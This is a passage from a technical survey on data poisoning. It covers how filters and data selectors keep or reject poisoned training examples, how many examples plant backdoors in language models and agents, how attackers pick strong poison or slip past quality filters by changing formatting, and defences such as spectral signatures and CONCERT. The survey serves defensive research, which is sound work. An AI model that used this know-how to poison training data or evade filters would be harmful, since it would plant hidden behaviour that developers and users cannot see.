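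Comparing candidates only with harmful answers would be a poor safeguard. When He and colleagues left safe refusals out of the comparison, the Dolly examples most similar to the harmful answers led to a compliance rate of 5%, compared with 48% for the least similar. A more direct check is to fine-tune one model on the selected data and another on a random sample, then test both on harmful requests. Ordinary moderation tools flagged few of Guan and colleagues' examples, but adding as few as five safety examples to the training data reduced the harm.

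### Quality filters for pretraining data

Filtering pretraining data is much harder because the data comes from huge crawls of the web. Filters typically remove pages in the wrong language, repetitive text, and pages that a classifier rates as poor. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), an English-language filter kept 28.2% of one pool, and the full DCLM-Baseline process kept 2.1%. A filter that keeps 2.1% could in theory have an E of up to 48.

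Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested filters on output from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately wrong text and code to the programs that collect training data. Three annotators examined 322 of its documents and found that 68% contained invented facts, broken logic or misused software functions. The researchers ran the service's output, raw web pages and raw GitHub code through four public filtering pipelines.

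| Pipeline | Poison kept | Raw data kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% | 0.99 |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% | 3.3 |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% | 1.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5 |

When poison is rare, this ratio is close to E. C4 and FineWeb appear to favour poison when it is compared with all the raw web pages, only 28.1% of which were in English. If all the pages that survived were English, neither pipeline favoured poison over ordinary English text. On that assumption, C4 kept about 54% of the English pages and FineWeb about 31%, and the corresponding ratios for the poison are 0.93 and 0.42.

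The quality classifier in the DCLM pipeline did favour the poisoned text. On its own, it accepted 42.6% of that text and 11.2% of real English pages. Most of the poisoned text is written like technical documentation, which the classifier may score higher than a typical web page.

Most of the poisoned text that the pipelines removed failed a formatting rule that requires most words to contain a letter. The same rule removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation. This protection is fragile because an attacker can change the format without changing the content. In a related test with meaningless generated text, Zhang and colleagues found that adding final punctuation alone raised the share that passed FineWeb from 16.4% to 91.9%.

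Perplexity filters have a similar weakness. They usually remove text that is hard for a language model to predict, but the poisoned text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so it looked more natural than real web text. Perplexity filters work better against clumsy triggers. In a test on movie reviews, a perplexity filter kept reviews containing a rare trigger word 3.4 percentage points less often than the clean versions. The trigger made no difference to survival in the three text pipelines, which don't use perplexity.

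Removing near-duplicates would not have helped much against Poison Fountain, since 98% of the 2,000 responses the researchers collected were unique. It worked better against another tool, which reused a small number of pages under different addresses.

Quality filters can catch some poisoned text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a quality classifier rated all the poisoned pretraining texts as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to make these texts look natural.

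An attacker can also hide poison on an otherwise genuine page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by replacing real comments on web pages with poisoned ones that averaged 37.5 words. After text extraction, 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments passed the filters used for Dolma 3, a public pretraining dataset, compared with 7.2% of the pages with their original comments. The filters thus mildly favored the clean pages, with a ratio of 0.76 between the two pass rates. They score each page as a whole, so a short comment has limited influence on the score.

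### Image-text data

For models trained on images paired with captions, the results of filtering also depend on the attack. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested a filter designed to find backdoored pairs. Across eight attacks, training on the filtered data reduced attack success rates from 75% to 100% down to between 0% and 15%.

*BadCLIP++* (2026) describes poison that is much harder to filter out. Its backdoors fit the meaning of the image and caption, so the poisoned pairs resemble clean ones, and they evaded three data-filtering defences better than the other attacks compared. Those defences were designed to detect poison, so a quality filter that checks only whether a caption matches its image would be even less likely to reject such well-matched pairs.

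## Does selecting more poison do more harm?

Selecting more poison usually does more harm, but the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set. A selector that picks poisoned examples less often than clean ones can still keep enough to plant a backdoor, and one that favours them can keep too few. Some poisoned examples are also much more effective than others. In clean-label attacks, the most effective ones tend to come from hard or unusual images, which novelty-seeking selectors tend to favour.

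### Share and number

The enrichment factor E describes the share of poison, not the amount. If a selector keeps a fraction b of a pool containing m poisoned examples, it selects E × b × m of them.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) tested attacks on training sets of different sizes and concluded that researchers cannot compare attacks by the percentage of poison alone.

Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of whether harm depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's text. Each poisoned document began normally, then contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish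 whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate. They fitted this curve to the results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

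attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

Suppose a pool of 10 million documents contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and 250 are enough to plant the backdoor. One selector avoids poison, with an E of 0.5, and keeps 60% of the pool. The share of poison falls from 0.01% to 0.005%, but the selector still keeps 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 300 poisoned documents, so the attack works. Another selector favours poison, with an E of 5, but keeps only 1% of the pool. The share of poison rises to 0.05%, but only 50 poisoned documents remain, which is probably too few for the attack to work.

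More generally, if an attack needs T poisoned examples, a selector keeps too few only when E is below T/(bm). In this pool, that threshold is 0.42 with the 60% budget and 25 with the 1% budget.

### How many poisoned examples are enough?

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The threshold was similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

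*SilentCall* (2026) found that it took many more poisoned examples to make an AI agent use a tool in a way the attacker wanted. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. It could fail with 750, even when they made up 49% of the data, but often succeeded with about 1,000.

Later training also affects how much harm the poison does. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent ran the attacker's command in response to just 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger, even with 32 attempts at each prompt.

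| Study | Backdoor behaviour | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Complying with harmful requests | About 50 were enough |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | Answering in German | 50 to 90 were enough |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Producing gibberish | 250 were enough, 100 were not |
| *SilentCall* | Making a hidden tool call | About 1,000 were often enough |
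| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command | 2,500 had little effect |

Training settings can also change the threshold. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, later training on clean data mostly removed the backdoor.

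Poison was also less efficient when concentrated in a few training batches. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and putting many poisoned examples in one batch gives it fewer. This could slightly reduce the harm from a selector that fills nearly half of a training batch with poison, as entropy selection did in the first round of Zhi and colleagues' attack.

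The share of poison still affects how easily a developer could notice the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, 36 models learned the backdoor from datasets that were at most half poison, and 31 of them showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour was more likely to appear without the trigger, where ordinary testing could reveal it.

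### Poison sets of the same size

Zhi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.698 between the selection of poisoned examples and attack success in active learning. The two are closely related but far from interchangeable, partly because sets with the same number of poisoned examples can produce attacks of very different strength.

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three backdoors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model refuse harmless requests, give a destructive computer command or agree to harmful requests. The researchers kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same, and changed only which examples from a candidate pool they poisoned. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%.

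Their method, SAILS, trains a small model to predict the strength of a whole poison set from its text, then checks the most promising sets by fine-tuning on them. The table shows results from a smaller version of the experiment, with two to five poisoned examples and 100 or 200 clean ones. The last three methods each used 1,500 fine-tuning runs to find a strong set.

| How the researchers chose the poison set | Refusal | Command | Harmful compliance |
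|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average result | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Highest individual influence scores | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% |

In the refusal test, 82% of the random sets had no effect. A defence that works against random poison may therefore have been tested only against weak attacks.

An example's effect also depends on the others in the set. In the refusal test, the four examples that were strongest on their own reached 49% together, while a set built up one example at a time reached 76%. Four copies of the strongest example had no effect. The best set covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events.

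*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also suggests that the variety of poisoned examples matters. In some scenarios, 100 poisoned examples gave a success rate of at least 99%, while in others the rate stayed below 8% even with twice the share of poison. The paper suggests that the poisoned examples in the less successful attacks may have covered too narrow a range of topics.

If an attacker submitted 100 poisoned examples in ten tight groups, a coverage selector might keep one from each group. This would remove 90% of the poison but keep most of its variety, so the harm could fall by much less than 90%. Nobody has tested this directly, and ten examples could be too few for many attacks to work.

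How the attacker writes the poison can matter even more. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document, each making up 0.1% of the pretraining data. One kind contained conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the attacker's command. The other stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a technical note. With the same trigger, the final success rates were 3.2% for the conversations and 92.7% for the prose. If a dataset contained equal amounts of both, a filter that removed only the conversations would halve the poison but leave the more effective kind.

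Muhamed and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters. When every training update used the whole dataset, doubling the clean data while keeping the same poison reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Such an update averages over all the examples, so the extra clean data roughly halves the poison's influence. With small batches, which are more common in practice, the success rate still reached 71% in some runs.

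Their models trained on the same data 50 times, which may be why so few poisoned examples were enough. A small selected set may therefore be less safe than its number of poisoned examples suggests, since developers have enough compute to train on it many times.

### Which clean examples make strong poison?

An attacker makes a backdoored image by adding a trigger to a clean image, called the carrier. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) were the first to show, in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, that the choice of carrier matters. They trained a classifier on a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, counted how often it forgot the attacker's label for each poisoned image, and found that it never forgot the label for 66% of them.

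These easily remembered images contributed little to the attack. When the researchers removed poisoned images starting with the least forgotten, attack success barely fell until 40% of them were gone, whereas removing images at random weakened the attack from the start. By repeatedly replacing the least forgotten images with new ones, the researchers matched the success rate of randomly chosen poison with 47% to 75% as many images.

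Adding more poison also had diminishing returns. As the number of poisoned images rose, the model learned the trigger more easily, and the number of images it forgot more than once stayed about the same.

*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to use the model's confidence as well as forgetting, since examples with low-confidence predictions tend to be harder and more informative. With poison equal to 1% of the clean data, the extended method raised attack success on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% to 92.3%.

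Carriers make a larger difference in clean-label attacks. *Wicked Oddities* (Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen et al., 2025) studies an attacker who supplies images for only one class and cannot see the rest of the data. When a poisoned image is typical of its class, the model can learn the label from the usual features and ignore the trigger, but it relies more on the trigger when the image is unusual, because the trigger is then a more helpful clue.

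The researchers used a public image model to measure each image's average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the same class, then added the trigger to the most distant images. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set.

| Trigger | Random carriers | Unusual carriers |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 45.0% | 92.1% |
| Blend | 37.6% | 60.9% |
| SIG | 60.5% | 85.4% |

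The gains were smaller on traffic signs. With a similar selection method, success with the BadNets trigger rose only from 5.8% to 10.9%.

Another of their tests poisoned just 25 images using Narcissus, an attack with a specially optimised trigger. The average success rate was 13% with easy carriers, 56% with random ones and 90% with hard ones. Suppose a pool contained 25 easy and 25 hard images poisoned this way, and two selectors each kept half of the pool. If one kept all the easy poisoned images and none of the hard ones, and the other did the reverse, both would have an E of 1, but the second could leave a far more effective backdoor.

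### Do selectors favour the strongest poison?

The clean-label results suggest that a selector favouring unusual or difficult images could pick the most harmful poison first, as long as the trigger doesn't change the images' scores much. Distance from neighbours is closely related to the scores that coverage selectors use, and Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.504 between their distance score and EL2N. Choosing carriers with higher EL2N scores also made the attack stronger.

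However, the attacker scores the clean image, while the selector scores the version with the trigger. Uncertainty selection is therefore likely to choose a hard image that carries the trigger only before the model has learned the trigger. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, putting triggers on the hardest images did little to defeat a selector that measured entropy throughout training.

Selectors and attackers overlap more directly on forgetting, because both can apply the same forgetting count to the same poisoned images. In Xia, Li and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned images that a forgetting-based selector would keep were the most effective ones. Such a selector could discard 40% of the poison and barely weaken the backdoor.

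The evidence from dirty-label attacks is less clear. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared the features of each clean image with those of its poisoned version. Poisoning the 500 images that changed least gave a stronger attack than poisoning the 500 that changed most, but both sets did worse than randomly chosen images. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety among the most similar images. Choosing 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar images worked better than selecting by similarity alone or at random from all images. With a ResNet-18 classifier and the Blend trigger, this raised the average success rate across four training settings from 88.3% to 94.4%.

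They argue that these images are hard because the poisoned version looks almost the same as the clean one but has a different label. Difficulty selection may therefore favour these images until the model learns the trigger, but there is no particular reason why coverage selection would.

Li, Xia and colleagues also link strong carriers to low curvature, which means that the loss changes smoothly around an example. Images with low curvature tend to be clear and typical of their class, so a selector that favours unusual images might miss them. Tests with different triggers showed that a carrier's strength depends on how it combines with the trigger, not on the clean image alone, so a selector that favours hard clean images will not necessarily favour the strongest poison.

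None of these carrier studies ran a data selector on the poisoned pool before training. A direct test would compare models trained on a selector's subset with models trained on random subsets that match its counts of clean and poisoned examples. Higher attack success with the selector's subset would suggest that the selector had kept unusually strong poison, although its choice of clean examples could also contribute.

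## Can a curator reject bad data without losing rare useful data?

A curator can reject much bad data with little loss of overall accuracy, but no known method reliably separates harmful outliers from rare useful ones by how unusual they look. Other evidence helps, such as whether the model's prediction eventually matches the label, whether a second selector also gives the example a high score, and who supplied it.

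An outlier filter can remove the examples that a novelty-seeking selector is meant to find. *Double-Cross Attacks* points out that anomalous-looking examples carry the novelty that active learning needs, as long as they are correctly labeled. Selectors that avoid outliers have the same problem. Density-aware coverage skips isolated examples, and RHO-LOSS skips examples that a holdout model cannot predict, whether they are junk or merely rare.

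### How much rare examples matter

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured the value of unusual examples. They defined how much a model memorises an example as:

memorisation = P(model gives the example's label after training on it) − P(same, after training without it)

If a model has a 0.95 probability of predicting an example's label correctly when trained on that example and 0.10 when trained without it, the memorisation score is 0.85. The rest of the data therefore does little to help the model predict that label. The researchers estimated the scores by training thousands of models on random subsets containing 70% of the data.

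On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. These included label errors and useless outliers as well as atypical images. Removing them all still lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for training images that strongly affected accuracy on a particular test image. On CIFAR-100, they found such images for 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which depended strongly on only one training image. When they removed the influential training images, accuracy on the 888 fell from 72% to 45%. Some of the benefit of these training images came from near-duplicates in the test set, but in most pairs of training and test images, the influence was weaker and the two were usually different photographs of similar objects.

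Examples are hardest to judge when the pool contains nothing similar. If it has only one photograph of an unusual bee, a curator can't check the label against a second photograph. Feldman and Zhang draw on Feldman's earlier theory, in which useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and label errors, so a model has to memorise some useless examples to learn the useful ones.

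The choice of features also affects what a filter can find. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of a network that had already trained on all of CIFAR-100, 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. That network had already placed the memorised images close to others in their class, so a distance-based filter that used its features could miss both rare images and label errors.

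### Hard examples and wrong labels

Training history can partly separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* that entropy stays high for both, but that the model usually comes to predict the given label when it is correct and keeps predicting a different one when it is wrong. Their score adds up the entropy from every epoch, counted as positive when the model predicts the given label and negative when it does not.

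The illustrative values below show the effect.

| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Hard, correct label | −1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Wrong label | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −3.3 |

If the signs were ignored, the hard image and the mislabelled one would both total 3.3. The method sets its cut-off by moving a random sample of images into a made-up class and taking their average score.

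The separation is far from perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that are mislabelled) and recall (the share of mislabelled images that the method flags). On photographs of skin lesions with 10% realistic label errors, F1 was 48% with the signs and 35% without them. If precision and recall were both 48%, deleting the flagged images would remove slightly more correct labels than wrong ones and still leave over half the errors. F1 reached 81% on CIFAR-100N, but about 40% of the labels there are wrong, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

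This score would probably miss a backdoor, because the model predicts the attacker's label once it has learned the trigger. Cumulative entropy, by contrast, avoids most backdoored images but may favour mislabelled ones.

Some difficult examples do harm even though their labels are mostly right. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that difficult examples lowered performance when used to align a language model with human preferences. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, which suggests that label errors were not the main cause. However, flipping would also have spoiled the correct labels, so a sizeable minority could still have been wrong.

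### Finding backdoors in feature space

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a widely used method for detecting poisoned examples from a model's features. A model that has learned a trigger represents it strongly, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label. This tends to separate the features of poisoned examples from those of clean examples with the same label.

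The method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset.
2. For each label, collect the features of every example and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction v in which these features vary most, using singular value decomposition.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

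The score is:

score(x) = ((features of x − average features for its label) · v)²

Suppose 90 clean images have two features, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and ten poisoned images all lie at (10, 0). The average for all 100 images is (1, 0). The variance is 9.9 horizontally and 0.9 vertically, so v, the direction of greatest variance, is horizontal. Each poisoned image scores (10 − 1)² = 81, while the clean images score about 2 on average.

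Tran and colleagues prove that this direction separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data if

squared distance between the two group averages ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the examples with that label, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24.5σ apart when 1% are. Detection can still work at smaller distances, but the guarantee is weakest for the small amounts of poison a careful attacker would use.

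In tests on CIFAR-10, the researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of 5,000. In their main results, the detector left at most 57 of the poisoned images in the data, and often none. In the worst case, the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining.

The method also removes many clean images. It discards 1.5 times the maximum expected number of poisoned images from every class, because the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a maximum of 250, it discards 3,750 images across ten classes, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, but that doesn't rule out the loss of a few rare kinds of image, which would have little effect on overall accuracy.

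The score doesn't distinguish poison from a rare group. If the ten points at (10, 0) were photographs of an unusual breed, they would also score 81. Tran and colleagues tested a mixed class by combining cats and dogs into "pets", and the detector removed all the poison. But the two groups were equally large, which is an easier case than a small group of valid images.

Researchers still build on the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code. All the tested attacks on these models could reach 100% success, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

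### Attacks that remove the separation

The detector fails when poisoned and clean examples have similar features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on a class with 100 poisoned images and about 800 clean ones, with the detector set to flag 135 images. For most class pairs, it flagged none of the poisoned images, and at best it flagged about half. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, so in most cases the poisoned images looked more ordinary to the detector than the clean ones did.

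Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed poison to prevent this separation. Some of the images with a trigger keep their correct labels, so the model has to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger. The triggers also vary, which scatters the poisoned images so that they don't form an obvious group. The attacks evaded existing detectors that rely on separation and still had a high success rate.

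Scattering poison into empty parts of feature space would also make a coverage selector pick more of it, but isolated examples could be easier to detect. An attacker therefore has to balance getting more poison selected against avoiding detection.

### When a backdoor is also an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other pictures with hats as cats. A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible and correctly labeled, so a detector has no obvious basis for rejecting it.

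An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. The training images that cause this are valid, and deleting them would remove much of the model's ability to recognize tennis balls.

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
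|---|---|
| Poison and clean data separate in feature space | An attacker can design poison that blends in |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | A hat is larger but still looks natural |
| Poison does not help accuracy on clean data | Clean-label poison can help |
| Common features are enough for an accurate model | Many useful features are rare |

Their alternative is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature that appears in k training examples, strength is the improvement from adding one more:

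strength(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average performance on examples with that feature. A successful backdoor must be strong at some point, because the model does not respond to the trigger when trained without poison but responds reliably when trained with enough of it.

The researchers looked for the strongest feature by training 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and looking for groups of examples that greatly improved the models' predictions on one another. They usually removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores. The table gives accuracy on test images with the trigger, so higher is better.

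| Attack | Poison | No defence | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

Spectral signatures did much worse on dirty-label poison in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests than in Tran and colleagues' tests. Khaddaj and colleagues used a different network, their own version of the detector and more poison, any of which could explain the difference. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an earlier defence based on the third assumption in the list, did slightly better than the strongest-feature method in six of their eight tests but much worse in one.

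The strongest-feature assumption also puts rare useful data at risk. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. If a pool contained a weak backdoor and a distinctive breed with the same number of examples, the method could remove the breed. The method reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 for spectral signatures, but the researchers did not check whether the extra loss came from rare images.

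### Sparse neighbourhoods in image-text data

The filter in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* needs no class labels. It compares how isolated an image is with how isolated its neighbours are:

score(x) = average over the k nearest neighbours o of dₖ(x)/dₖ(o)

Here dₖ(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.9 for an image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3. An image in an evenly sparse region would score about 1, so the method does not penalise sparseness alone.

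When a model has learned the trigger, backdoored images form a tight group, so each normally has close neighbours. The researchers avoid this by scoring images in random batches of 1,024. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.1 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch and looks isolated.

The same effect could harm a coverage selector. If a developer ran farthest-first selection separately on small batches to save time, the selector could pick nearly every member of a tight group instead of about one.

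The researchers tested ten attacks on the 2.3 million image-text pairs they could still download from CC3M, a web dataset. With a ResNet-50 image model, the AUC was at least 97% for every attack. With a vision transformer, it ranged from 71% to 99%, and was lowest for a clean-label attack that succeeded only 19% of the time. The low-loss score from Anti-Backdoor Learning had an AUC of only 24% to 65%, so poison that can be detected by its loss in ordinary classification may not be detectable that way here.

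When poison is very rare, even an excellent detector removes mostly clean data. Removing 1% of the pairs was enough to stop an attack that poisoned 0.01% of them, but at least 99 of every 100 pairs removed were clean. Removing 10% had little effect on accuracy, but these models classified only about 17% of ImageNet images correctly, so measuring their accuracy would probably not reveal a loss of rare knowledge.

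Some of the unpoisoned data was clearly worth removing. The highest-scoring images included notices that a picture was no longer available, still paired with the original captions, and 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. The researchers recovered a trigger based on this cake from their own model, with an attack success rate of 92%, and from a public model trained on a larger dataset, with a rate of 99%. As with the tennis ball, no attacker seems to have been involved.

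### Using supplier records as evidence

A curator who cannot judge an example by its appearance may still know who supplied it. CONCERT, Ren and colleagues' defence for instruction data, first tests whether the selector picks more of any supplier's records than chance would predict. If a supplier provides n of the N records in a pool and the selector picks k records, the number of that supplier's records picked under random selection follows a hypergeometric distribution with a mean of kn/N. The test calculates the probability that random selection would pick at least as many of the supplier's records as the selector did.

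Suppose ten suppliers each provide 1,000 records and the selector keeps 1,500. Random selection would take about 150 from each, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the selector took 240 from one supplier, the excess would be more than eight standard deviations. If an attacker spread the same excess over six suppliers, each would have about 165 selected records. For any one supplier, a count that high occurs by chance about 9% of the time.

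Ren and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests. With the poison spread over six suppliers, the detection rate was 48% for false facts and 34% for insecure code. A stricter correction for testing many suppliers reduced these rates to 29% and 17%. With that correction, the test raised a false alarm in 3% to 5% of simulations that assigned records to suppliers at random.

The test can flag a good supplier, even though it does not penalise a record for being unusual. A novelty-seeking method should select many records from a clinic that provides scans of rare diseases, because the clinic's data are different. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason to review the supplier, not as proof of an attack. The test also depends on accurate supplier records, which a developer may not have for text collected from the web.

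### Taking the worse of two ranks

CONCERT then selects records again using two selectors. It converts each selector's scores to percentile ranks, where 0 is best, and pairs the original selector with the one whose ranks correlate least with the original's. It assigns each record the worse of its two ranks and fills the budget with the records whose assigned ranks are lowest.

| Record | Original selector | Second selector | Average rank | Worse rank |
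|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1% | 40% | 20.5% | 40% |
| Clean | 25% | 22% | 23.5% | 25% |

In this illustration, averaging the ranks would favour the poisoned record, while taking the worse rank favours the clean one.

The original selector in Ren and colleagues' tests was DEITA. CONCERT paired it with AlpaGasus for false facts and with IFD for insecure code.

| Measure | False facts | Insecure code |
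|---|---|---|
| E with DEITA alone | 3.59 | 6.67 |
| E with CONCERT | 0.67 | 0 |
| Valued clean data kept by CONCERT | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| Valued clean data kept by the second selector alone | 51.4% | 60.1% |

In one training run, CONCERT also reduced the harm from false facts by 75%, and it eliminated insecure code in all three runs. It requires no examples of poison, but it needs a second set of scores. For about 5,500 records, scoring took 0.97 GPU-hours with AlpaGasus and 0.07 with DEITA.

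"Valued" clean data here means records that DEITA rated highly, so the retention figures show that CONCERT preserved DEITA's preferences, not that it kept rare useful examples. If one selector ranked a rare useful example highly but the other ranked it poorly, CONCERT would drop it.

The method guarantees that every selected record ranks above a cut-off with both selectors, but it does not limit how many of those records are poisoned. The cut-off can also be quite loose. If the two rankings were independent, a fraction t² of the records would be in the top fraction t of both. Filling a 15% budget would then require t² = 0.15, so the cut-off would be the top 39% or so of each ranking.

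The choice of second selector matters. If the original selector puts all the poison near the top and the second ranks it at random, about 39% of the poison would survive, for an E of about 2.6. That is well below 6.67 but still higher than random sampling would give. To bring E below 1, the second selector has to rank the poison worse than typical clean data. Ren and colleagues likewise found that pairing DEITA with an arbitrary selector did not reliably make it safe.

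Choosing responses to suit both selectors got no insecure code past CONCERT and had little effect with false facts, raising E only from 0.44 to 0.56 in a pool where DEITA alone had an E of 1.64. But the attacker in this test could only choose among responses from a fixed generator. The researchers did not test an attacker that learned to write new responses for both selectors.

### Mixing selectors and random examples

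Researchers have tested several ways of combining selectors. In the insecure-code pool, DEITA alone selected all 93 poisoned records. Ranking each record by the average of its DEITA and IFD ranks reduced that to seven, and using the worse of the two ranks reduced it to zero. In active learning, Miller, Hu and colleagues also reduced the damage from an attack by mixing selection rules.

If two selectors each fill half of the selected set, a rare or poisoned example can get in when only one of them ranks it highly. Requiring both to agree keeps out more poison, but also more of the rare examples that only one selector ranks highly.

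Adding random examples dilutes the poison without identifying it. The insecure-code pool had 1,488 records, 93 of them poisoned, and a budget of 223. Suppose DEITA chose 111 records and random sampling chose the other 112. If the poison were spread evenly through DEITA's original selection, about 50 poisoned records would get in, for an E of 3.6. But as with the attack on entropy selection, mixing would not help if the poisoned records had the highest scores, because all 93 would fit in DEITA's half.

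Choosing a portion of the data at random gives every rare example some chance of selection, even if none of the selectors would pick it. It also gives the curator a baseline sample to inspect, which could reveal whether the selector favours a particular supplier or kind of record. Ren and colleagues tested a fully random selection, which had an E close to 1, but not a partly random one. Zhi and colleagues did not test their suggestion of choosing selection rules at random.
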